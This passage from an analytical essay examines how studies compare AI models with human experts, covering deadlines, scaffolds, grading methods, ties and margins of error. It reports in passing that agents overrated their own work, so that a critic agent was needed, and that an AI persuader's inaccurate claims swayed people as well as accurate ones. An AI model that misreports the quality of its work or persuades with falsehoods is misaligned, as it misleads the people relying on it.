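The agents in RE-Bench used models from 2024. Current models can work productively for much longer, so the 8-hour crossover is weak evidence about them. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes an agent tested on MLE-Bench, a collection of past data-science competitions in which a model wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the human entrants. The agent's medal rate was 70.7% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 48, so it was still improving on the second day, though by only 5.3 points. No people repeated the competitions under the same limits, so these results don't show where a new crossover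 would be, or whether there is one.

Equal hours are one of several reasonable ways to match the two sides, and each answers a different question:

| Rule | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Same time on the clock | Who does better work by a deadline? | Short limits favour AI, which reads and types faster |
| Same spending | Who does better work for the money? | A budget that covers a long AI run may buy very little of an expert's time |
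| Each side's normal working conditions | Could AI replace the way people do this job now? | Researchers have to know what normal conditions are for both |

Most employers care about normal conditions, but a study that uses them can't show whether a model won because it was more capable or because it had more time. Careful researchers record scores at several points in time, as METR did, so that readers can see whether the result depends on the deadline.

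The same choice arises with tools and information. Both sides need the same files, and if one can search the web or ask the client a question, the other should be able to as well. It is harder to decide whether the experts may use AI. Many professionals now use it every day, so a ban makes them work in an unusual way, and it is difficult to enforce when they work from home. Suppose ten experts would average 40% without help, but two of them paste the task into a chatbot and score 100%. The human baseline rises to 52% and now partly measures AI. Screen recordings would catch most of this, though some experts would refuse to take part if they were recorded.

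### Live contests and finished work

Researchers can avoid recruiting anyone by comparing the model with work that experts have already done. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelancers' past projects. Finished work is cheaper to obtain, and the expert often had a real client to satisfy or a professional reputation to protect. But the expert usually worked under different conditions from the model, perhaps years earlier and for a different purpose.

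EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind on 100 scientific coding tasks. For each task, an agent received a working program and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, using development data to check its progress. The agent's program was then scored on hidden test cases, and the agent won if it scored higher than an expert's solution. Claude Opus 5.5 won on 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61.

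Claude was more than 5 points ahead of the expert on 72 tasks, so most of its wins were not marginal. But nothing in the news report indicates that the experts had 12 hours, had the same development data or were trying to maximise the score on the hidden tests. A scientist may accept slightly lower accuracy on one kind of data to make a program readable or able to work on many kinds. An agent told to raise one score has no reason to make that compromise. If an expert's solution was public, it may also have been in the model's training data.

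EconoTimes does not name the researchers or explain who wrote the expert solutions, which makes the 86% win rate weaker evidence than a result from a published paper. Each system also had only one run per task. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on that win rate is about 7 points, and Claude's lead of 5 tasks over GPT-6.1 Sol could easily be chance. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that current agents often beat an expert's existing solution when a program can score the output and the agent has hours to improve it. EconoTimes points out that the tasks excluded research that needs physical experiments, new data or human judgement of the results.

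Expert solutions are harder to beat when the expert was pursuing the same goal. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents had to train a small model to be better at software tasks, and the researchers compared the results with a training recipe that experts had built. This recipe raised the small model's score by 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that Claude Opus 5.5 trained scored 0.006 lower than the one trained with the experts' recipe, doing better on 18 of the 173 tasks and worse on another 18. *Singularity-Bench* describes this as matching the expert recipe. Based on these counts, a rough 95% interval on the difference is 0.07 either way, so the agent's recipe could be somewhat better or worse than the experts'.

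A live contest can be unequal too. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of *automated alignment researchers*, which are AI agents that devise and test ways to train unwanted behaviour out of a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied them to ten problems, including deception and flattery. Their measure was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

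share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model starts at 60 out of 100 and reaches 94, the method has gained 34 of the 40 missing points, or closed 85% of the gap. The automated researchers' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem.

Anthropic also asked 28 human safety researchers to devise methods, giving each up to eight hours. Claude outscored them, and on deception its best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic views the result "less as a direct comparison" and more as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. The human researchers could not revise their submissions, while Claude could test an idea, see how it failed and try again.

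To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose the share of the gap that untested ideas close is normally distributed, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Anyone who tries 20 such ideas and keeps the best can expect it to close about 68% of the gap, without being any better at thinking of ideas. Comparing Claude with the best of 28 human proposals partly makes up for this, since the best of 28 would close about 70% on average, but it doesn't account for what Claude learned between attempts. A fairer comparison would give the researchers the same opportunity to train a model, look at the results and revise, though this would take far more than eight hours of each person's time.

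Chen and colleagues also tested the value of human ideas by using them as the starting direction for the automated researchers. This did not improve the results, which suggests that the agents may not need experienced researchers to set their direction on problems of this sort. The test did not measure what those researchers could have achieved with the same feedback as the agents.

All ten problems had benchmarks that could score a method, but much of a researcher's job is deciding what to measure, so an agent can beat people at raising a known score and still be far from doing their job. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model "remains far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

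### What the model has to work with

Researchers can also handicap the model through their choice of scaffold. In late 2025, a team that runs public agent leaderboards tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The model scored 42% in the team's own scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose to 78% when Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The gap between scaffolds was much smaller for other models. The team also corrected some grading errors and then declared the benchmark solved, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard*. If scientists had averaged 60% on the same tasks, the choice of scaffold alone would have determined whether the model appeared better or worse than they were.

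No single scaffold is best for every model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) reports scores on 98 scientific tasks for models in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47.0 in Claude Code and 32.9 in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.1 in Claude Code and 37.6 in Codex. Which of these two models ranks higher therefore depends on which scaffold a study uses.

Changing the scaffold can also change which model ranks first. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 fully solved the most tasks in the Claude Code and OpenCode scaffolds, but two OpenAI models tied for first in a third scaffold, Cline. In *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol led Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.4 points in Codex and trailed it by 4.5 points in Claude Code. An expert comparison therefore tests a model together with its scaffold, and the report of that comparison should name both.

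Researchers can reasonably give every model the same scaffold or give each model the best scaffold available for it. Using the same scaffold makes the procedure uniform but may suit one model better than another. Using the best scaffold for each model is usually better for a comparison with people, because a study that lets experts use their preferred software should also give the model the tools that suit it. Researchers should tune the prompts and scaffold on separate practice tasks. If they keep adjusting them until the model does well on the test itself, the score will overstate how well it would do on new work. The experts need practice tasks too, so that they don't lose marks for misunderstanding the format.

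The Remote Labor Index chose the second option for its 2026 results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous setup than the original one, in which no agent had spent more than $30 on a project:

- Anthropic's models run in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. Both have an added tool for operating a computer by screenshots, clicks and typing.
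- Each agent has a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs for work such as 3D modelling, video and audio, plus a powerful graphics processor when the task needs one.
- A project can take up to 24 hours. The spending limit is $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5.
- A separate critic agent opens the files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back for revision, until it is satisfied or the money runs out.

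The researchers added the critic because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. They found that it improved results but give no figure. Fable 5 has a higher spending limit because its tokens cost more, and most of its projects would have hit a $50 cap before they were finished. The unequal limits make sense because the researchers wanted to know what each model could do if its budget rarely ran out. Equal limits would instead have shown which model was better value for $50.

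They also complicate the cost comparison with people. The median project in the original study cost $200 when a freelancer did it, so a Fable 5 run that reached its limit would cost three-quarters as much, not including the cost of checking the result.

Fable 5's automation rate was 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the original launch. Both the models and the setup changed in between, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone. The researchers could separate the two effects by running an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, in the new setup, but the Center's announcement doesn't include such a run. If Opus 4.6 rose from its earlier 4.2% to 8%, for example, about a third of the gap between its old score and Fable 5's would be due to the setup.

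Better prompting and scaffolding raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by 5 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench, so researchers can't use one study's figure to correct another's. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more reasoning effort and more context.

Extra attempts can raise a model's score too. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents must keep building on their own code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of tasks per run but 31.9% within four attempts. If every task had been equally difficult and each attempt independent, four attempts would have solved 56% (1 − 0.815⁴). The actual figure was lower because the agent tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. On the hardest tasks in *SWE-Nexus*, four attempts raised the average success rate across 12 models only from 7.4% to 10.2%.

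Counting the best of four attempts is reasonable when the user can tell which one succeeded. A programmer with a complete set of tests can run all four and keep the one that passes. A finance manager with four different revenue forecasts has no such test, and picking the right one may take as much expertise as writing it. In that case, the success rate for a single attempt, or for an attempt the agent chose without seeing the grades, is a fairer figure. If researchers do report the model's best of four, they should compare it with the best of four experts.

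## Grading work that has no single right answer

The finance manager who has to choose among four revenue forecasts has no answer key, and neither does a researcher who has to grade them. Two good forecasts may rest on different assumptions, and two competent managers may disagree about which is better. Researchers grade this kind of work in four main ways:

| Method | What decides the result | Main cost | What it can miss |
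|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pairwise comparison | Which of two unlabelled deliverables an expert prefers | Expert time for every comparison | How bad the losing work is |
| Written rubric | How well the deliverable meets stated criteria | Writing the criteria and checking each one | Anything the criteria leave out |
| Acceptance | Whether the person who would use the work would take it | Getting time from busy people | What the work could become after corrections |
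| Outcome in the world | What happened afterwards, such as money raised | Waiting, and collecting enough cases to average out luck | How the result came about |

The methods can give conflicting results for the same deliverable. An expert might prefer the model's sales forecast to a colleague's even though the model's omits something the rubric requires. The finance manager might accept the model's forecast anyway, and sales might then come in 20% below it.

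### Blind pairwise comparison

In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, rank two or more unlabelled deliverables and write down their reasons. They don't have to define good work in advance, so the method suits tasks where style and judgement matter. But Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. They ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts grade each deliverable, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour each, those comparisons would take one person nearly a year of full-time work, although experts who ranked several deliverables together would have saved some reading time.

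Graders can sometimes tell who did the work even after the labels are removed. The team cleaned the file names but didn't change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model's style could mark the work down out of dislike for AI, or grade it more leniently. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess which deliverable came from a person. A high success rate, such as 80%, would mean that the comparison was hardly blind.

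The experts often disagreed about the winner. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts who graded the same deliverable, with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The agreement score is 1 if two experts pick the same winner, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. The average was 71%. Picking winners at random would average 50%, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

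Agreement between graders also depends on how good the model is. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If two graders each picked 12.5% of its deliverables as winners at random, they would still agree 78% of the time (0.875² + 0.125²), because both would usually pick the human's work. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Disagreement therefore matters most when a model is about as good as the experts, which is also when people most want to know which did better.

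When graders reviewed GPT-5's losses a second time, they judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, but better than the human version in another 23%. It would be a mistake to count those reversals as wins for GPT-5, because nobody reviewed its original wins again. If new graders reversed 23% of all verdicts at random, GPT-5's win rate of 39% would gain 14 points from former losses (0.23 × 61) and lose 9 from former wins (0.23 × 39), ending at 44%. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, so if the original verdicts contained such errors, more careful graders would probably have put GPT-5 somewhat below 39%.

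A win rate also treats all losses alike. The reviewers called about 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, meaning the work would do real harm if someone used it, for instance by insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. If every comparison GPT-5 failed to win was a loss, about 1.8% of its deliverables were catastrophic. An expert's work on one of these tasks cost $361 on average. A firm that used GPT-5's work unchecked would save about that much per task, but it would lose the entire saving if catastrophic errors cost more than about $20,000 each (361 / 0.018). Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and cost savings leave out such mistakes.

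The experts' written reasons are useful because each preference combines judgments about several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on following instructions and doing calculations correctly. A client who needs a tax calculation and one who needs a sales presentation could reasonably choose different models, whatever the overall win rates.

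### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric separates these qualities by stating in advance what graders should look for. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compares a rubric, a checklist and a ranking on the same answers. Its 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on real European cases. Each question describes a situation in about 200 words and asks for a plan or recommendation. Six models answered without tools or files.

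Two experts independently graded each answer in three ways:

- They scored five qualities from 1 to 5: knowledge of the field, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication, and how practical the plan was.
- They marked each item on a checklist as a hit, partial or miss. The author of the question had written this list of 5 to 10 requirements along with it.
- They ranked all the answers by preference.

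An expert took about five hours to grade six answers to one question, or about 50 minutes per answer. With two experts for each of the 413 questions, this comes to about 4,130 hours. Grading with a rubric of this kind therefore doesn't take much less expert time than GDPval's comparisons.

Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer averages at least 3 out of 5 on the rubric and meets at least 60% of the checklist. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 34.1%. Human experts solved 92.4%, though they answered only 33 questions.

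That gap is probably too large, for two reasons. First, the experts who wrote the 33 human answers had also written the questions and checklists. Each knew what the list contained, so it is unsurprising that their answers met 94.9% of the requirements. A different expert in the same field might have written a sound plan that omitted two of the seven items. Second, the experts had revised each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the requirements in an automatic check. This removed material that was easy for models, but no similar filter removed material that was easy for human experts.

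The gap was much smaller on the five-quality rubric, which depends less on the author's list. Human answers averaged 4.33 and Fable 5's averaged 4.14. The rankings are better evidence that the experts were ahead, because graders put the human answer first in 74% of cases, compared with about 14% expected from choosing at random among seven answers. However, graders ranked the answers in the same review in which they marked the checklists, so the checklists may have influenced the rankings. The study would be more convincing if experts who had never seen the checklists had written the human answers.

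Checklists made grading somewhat more consistent. Arnal and colleagues measured consistency with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the preference rankings, τ was 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, two experts put about 67% of pairs in the same order. For rankings based on the checklist, τ was 0.43, which corresponds to about 72%. But graders can agree that an answer leaves out a works-council meeting and still disagree about whether the omission matters.

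Individual verdicts were unreliable, but the averages were fairly stable. The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, except that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were hard to separate among the harsh graders. The share of questions solved is less stable because it depends on the pass mark. Fable 5 met 61.9% of checklist requirements on average, just above the 60% pass mark, so a slightly higher mark might have considerably lowered the share it solved.

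Some studies combine methods. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, uses both pass-or-fail criteria and pairwise comparisons. Pass-or-fail criteria suit errors such as a wrong total, which is wrong however good the competing deliverable is, while pairwise comparisons suit qualities such as the persuasiveness of a slide, which few people could capture in a checklist.

### Acceptance by the person who would use the work

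In the MYCIN trial, specialists judged whether each prescription was acceptable, but they weren't treating the patients. A closer test is to ask the people who would have to deal with the consequences of accepting the work. METR did this in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which code changes enter a project, and found that about half of the test-passing repairs on SWE-bench Verified were not good enough to accept. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which together account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

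The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project). As a control, they also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. It asked them to apply their usual standards but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

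METR generally sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, and counted the rest as rejected. That could be unfair if the tests had failed good work. But when the maintainers separately checked failed changes, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had originally been merged. They thought the human changes were, on average, about 90% of the way to an acceptable version, so many of the rejections were probably over taste or small details. To adjust for this, METR divided every merge rate by 68%. A model with a merge rate of 34%, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%.

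After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The adjustment may be too small, because maintainers could have recognised some human changes from their own projects and approved them too readily. If their true acceptance rate for unfamiliar human work was 60%, the adjusted gap would be about 20 points.

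The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or failed to fix the reported fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which automatic tests barely measure, and GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models. The gap was much larger for pytest (43 points) than for scikit-learn (18 points). Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest code, so it's impossible to tell whether the project or that person has higher standards.

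The most important caveat is that the agents could not revise their work, whereas the 47 human changes were the final versions that projects merged. METR therefore compared the agents' first drafts with people's finished work. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. A fairer test would give the agent the maintainers' comments, let it resubmit, and count how many rounds and how much of the maintainers' time each accepted change took.

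The results also describe fairly old models and settings. METR used runs from before February 2026, when a major upgrade of the scaffold, environments and token limits significantly improved scores, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The study is only weak evidence about the speed of progress. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

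Acceptance is the strongest evidence of quality when the person accepting the work will suffer if it is bad. A maintainer has to keep the code running for years, whereas Apple can approve an app for its store without ever using it.

### Outcomes in the world

Researchers can avoid graders if the work leads to a result they can count. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used money raised on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money, so no model could have learned the results in training and no person could look them up. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise more. The researchers stored the predictions publicly before the results came in.

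Nineteen models each compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. For each model, the researchers ranked the projects by number of wins and measured the correlation with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The best of three MBA-trained investors reached 0.45 and got 67% of pairs right, while another reached only 0.04. The combined ranking from 346 managers reached 0.19.

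The comparison with 346 managers is weaker than the size of the group suggests. Each manager judged only three pairs, which gives 1,038 judgements for 870 comparisons, so the 0.19 describes a ranking combined from many managers' judgements, not how well a typical manager would rank 30 projects. The managers also earned only $7.50 plus a small chance of a bonus. The investors are a better comparison, but there were only three, and with 30 projects the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

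Csaszar and colleagues also compare the best of 19 models with the best of three investors, which favours the models. This advantage doesn't explain the whole result, since GPT-5 and several of its variants scored between 0.67 and 0.71. But the Claude models scored near the bottom, and a firm that chose a model before knowing the results could have chosen one of them.

Predicting the money raised is also easier to define than choosing a good investment. A project can raise millions and never deliver its product. An investor would normally meet the founders, watch the video and ask questions, none of which was possible with the summaries.

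Outcomes are more convincing when researchers randomly assign people to the AI or to a human expert, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first experiments, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

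In the final experiment, participants had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more, which is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is quite uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

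A donation is better evidence than a participant saying that a conversation was persuasive. But the participants were paid volunteers giving away part of a bonus, and the canvassers had to communicate by text. The sums at stake were also tiny. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 10-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised an extra 6.6 pence. The results don't show who would persuade more people to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account.

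The results also depend on when the effect is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers. In the policy experiments, when they asked again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

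Outcome measures can also reward undesirable methods. In the policy experiments, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate. A charity that judged its fundraisers only by donations might reward false claims without noticing, so someone also has to read the conversations.

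When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI probably won by providing much more information in the same conversation, which the outcome alone could not have shown.

### Why automated graders mislead

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often ask a model to do it. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, built from GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks, because random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The experts were about 21 points above that level and the grader was about 16 points above it, roughly a quarter less.

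The kind of error a grader makes matters even more than how often it makes one. When two experts have different tastes, their disagreements partly cancel out over many tasks. An automated grader may make the same mistake each time, and grading more tasks won't correct that. GDPval's grader agreed less with the experts on work by strong models from OpenAI, which made the grader. This fits other evidence that models often favour their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python and struggled with sounds other than speech.

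The Remote Labor Index provides the clearest example of a misleading score. Center for AI Safety researchers built an automated grader that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted its pass mark until it matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had given four earlier models combined. They then tried it on two newer models:

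| Model | Human evaluators | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 of 240 projects) | 17.9% (about 43) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 of 240 projects) | 18.8% (about 45) |

Even if the grader correctly passed all 15 of GPT-5.5's successful projects, it also passed about 28 of the 225 failures, or 12%. It passed only about 3% of all projects by earlier models. The pass mark that worked for older models' mistakes did not work for those of newer models, perhaps because newer models' work looks more finished even when it is wrong.

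In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and provide a realistic picture of the result. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude and misshapen. A grader can notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it. Current agents are often poor at that sort of work, which may cause them to fail as both designers and graders.

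The automated rankings of models were much more accurate than the scores. Their correlation with the human rankings was 0.90 across all the models tested. Arnal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used DeepSeek V4-Pro as a grader. Its rankings of answers agreed with an individual expert's more than two experts' rankings agreed with each other, but it spread the scores too widely. On the five-point rubric, the human graders put Fable 5 ahead of Mistral Large by 1.10 points, while DeepSeek put it ahead by 1.82.

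*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) also supports ranking models by pairwise comparison, finding that these rankings agree strongly with rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers. This counts against the worry that the comparisons mainly reward style, though it's less clear how far the finding extends to a bathroom design or a business plan. Rankings can also fail when models are close. The Remote Labor Index grader put Opus 4.8 less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5, while the human evaluators found that Opus 4.8 had completed a third more projects.

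Researchers can still save time by combining automated and human grading. Suppose an automated grader passes 43 of 240 projects. Human experts review all 43 and confirm 14. They also review a random 40 of the 197 that failed and find one that should have passed, which suggests about five among all 197. The corrected estimate is 19 successes, or about 8%, after 83 human reviews instead of 240. The experts would need to repeat this for every new model, because the Remote Labor Index shows that an adjustment based on old models can fail on new ones.

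### How GDPval-AA differs from GDPval

GDPval-AA is the automatically graded version of GDPval that Kapoor and colleagues likened to an outcome-only benchmark. It uses the same 220 public tasks, but its scores answer a different question. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes how each model works as an agent with a command line and web access. Models then judge pairs of deliverables without knowing which model produced them, and the results become an Elo score. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the other details of the current version in this table:

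| | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares a model's work with | An expert's deliverable | Other models' deliverables |
| Graders | Three experts from the occupation for each result | A panel of AI judges |
| Attempts per task | Three | One |
| Result | Win rate against experts | Elo score, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600 |

On the usual Elo scale, a model with a score of 1700 would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in about 64% of comparisons. As with AA-Briefcase, the scale has no human reference point, so this doesn't show how often the model would beat a professional.

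The reference point has also changed. According to the wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru, the previous version anchored its scale to human professional work, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. To interpret a "GDPval score", a reader needs to know whether it is a percentage or an Elo score, and whether experts or models did the grading.

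## Calculating what a win rate means

A GDPval result of 50% means roughly that graders liked the model's work as much as the professionals' on one set of tasks. It doesn't mean that the model is as reliable as a professional, or that its worst work is as good as their worst.

Suppose a model ruins 5% of its tasks and loses those comparisons, while the experts never ruin any. If it wins 52.6% of the other comparisons, its overall win rate is 50% (0.95 × 52.6%). Another model might reach 50% by doing slightly better than the expert on half the tasks and slightly worse on the rest. Most firms would prefer the second model, but the two win rates are identical because each comparison records only who won, not by how much. Rare failures may not show up in the sample. A model that fails disastrously on 1% of tasks has an 11% chance of completing 220 tasks without a disaster (0.99²²⁰).

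The overall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 14% on plain-text deliverables but 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Different occupations tend to produce different formats, so the format itself may not be the cause of the gap.

A win rate also depends on how good the experts' deliverables were. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval's tasks to study the economic value of AI, treats the comparisons as evidence only of relative quality and doesn't assume the experts' work was error-free.

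### How ties change the figure

Suppose a model and an expert are equally good. In 100 comparisons, the model wins 40, loses 40 and ties 20.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Count ties as wins | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Count each tie as half a win | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Leave ties out | 40 / 80 | 50% |

Two equally good sides each score 50% only under the last two methods. If ties count as wins, each scores 50% plus half the tie rate. A later poster by Patwardhan and colleagues compares wins plus ties with a "50% parity line", so a model slightly above that line may have lost more comparisons than it won.

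Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% includes ties, so it lost the other 52.4% of its comparisons and was below parity even if every tie counts as a win. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that GPT‑5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons. It lost the other 29.1%, so it won more than it lost unless ties made up at least 41.8% of all comparisons, which seems unlikely.

News reports can count ties as wins. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes the 47.6%, which includes ties, as how often the AI did better than an expert. The public GDPval leaderboard lists wins and wins plus ties separately, and Epoch AI shows wins alone by default, so one model can appear with two quite different scores.

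The original paper is unclear about whether its win rate includes ties. Its table of time and cost savings gives GPT-5 a win rate of 39.0%, which Patwardhan and colleagues define as how often graders rated the model's work better. That definition would exclude ties. But *Introducing GPT‑5.2* gives GPT-5 38.8% for wins and ties together, and wins alone can't exceed wins plus ties on the same data. The 39.0% therefore almost certainly includes ties, and the 0.2-point difference probably comes from small differences in the data or the averaging.

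### How much evidence 1,980 comparisons provide

Each GDPval score rests on nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. If all 1,980 were independent, the 95% margin of error on a score *p* would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 1,980)

For 47.6%, that is 2.2 points. But the nine comparisons for a task share the same request and expert deliverable. If that deliverable is poor, the model may win all nine, and the last eight wins add little evidence about how it would do on another task. If all nine verdicts matched on every task, there would be only 220 independent results, and the margin would be 6.6 points.

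The truth is somewhere in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction for questions that come in related groups, which works as a sliding scale between these two extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, gives a simple version from survey statistics. It divides the number of results by

1 + ρ(n − 1)

where *n* is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For GDPval, *n* is 9. Applied to Claude Opus 4.1's score, the formula gives these margins:

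| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent comparisons | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,980 | 2.2 points |
| 0.2 | 762 | 3.5 points |
| 0.4 | 471 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 220 | 6.6 points |

Experts agreed 71% of the time, which is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This suggests a correlation of roughly 0.4 between two experts' verdicts on the same deliverable, though the estimate is crude because the 71% covers all the models and counts a tie as half an agreement. The results of a model's separate attempts at the same task are probably less correlated. The margin would be 3 points if they were unrelated and 4.5 if they were as correlated as two experts' verdicts.

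These wider margins apply when a reader wants to know how the model would do on other tasks like these. If the claim is only about the 220 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no random error, and the margin is closer to 2 points.

Grading each task repeatedly makes its result more accurate, but researchers need new tasks to learn whether the result holds elsewhere. If they have the raw verdicts, they don't need to guess ρ. They can estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole groups of results instead of individual ones, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

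Small gaps between models therefore deserve little attention. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9% and GPT-5.4 at 83.0%. If graders made 1,980 comparisons per model, the margin of error on that 1.9-point gap would be about 2.3 points even if every comparison were independent. Claude Opus 4.1's 8.8-point lead over GPT-5 is more secure because its margin of error is about 6 points at a correlation of 0.4.

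Results for single occupations are far weaker evidence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formula for confidence intervals on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. GDPval has five public tasks for lawyers. If a model won four of the five, with one comparison each, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate of 45% to an impossible 115%. An exact calculation gives a range from 28% to over 99%.

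### From a win rate to hours saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also used win rates to estimate how much time experts could save. In their simplest scenario, an expert asks the model for one deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

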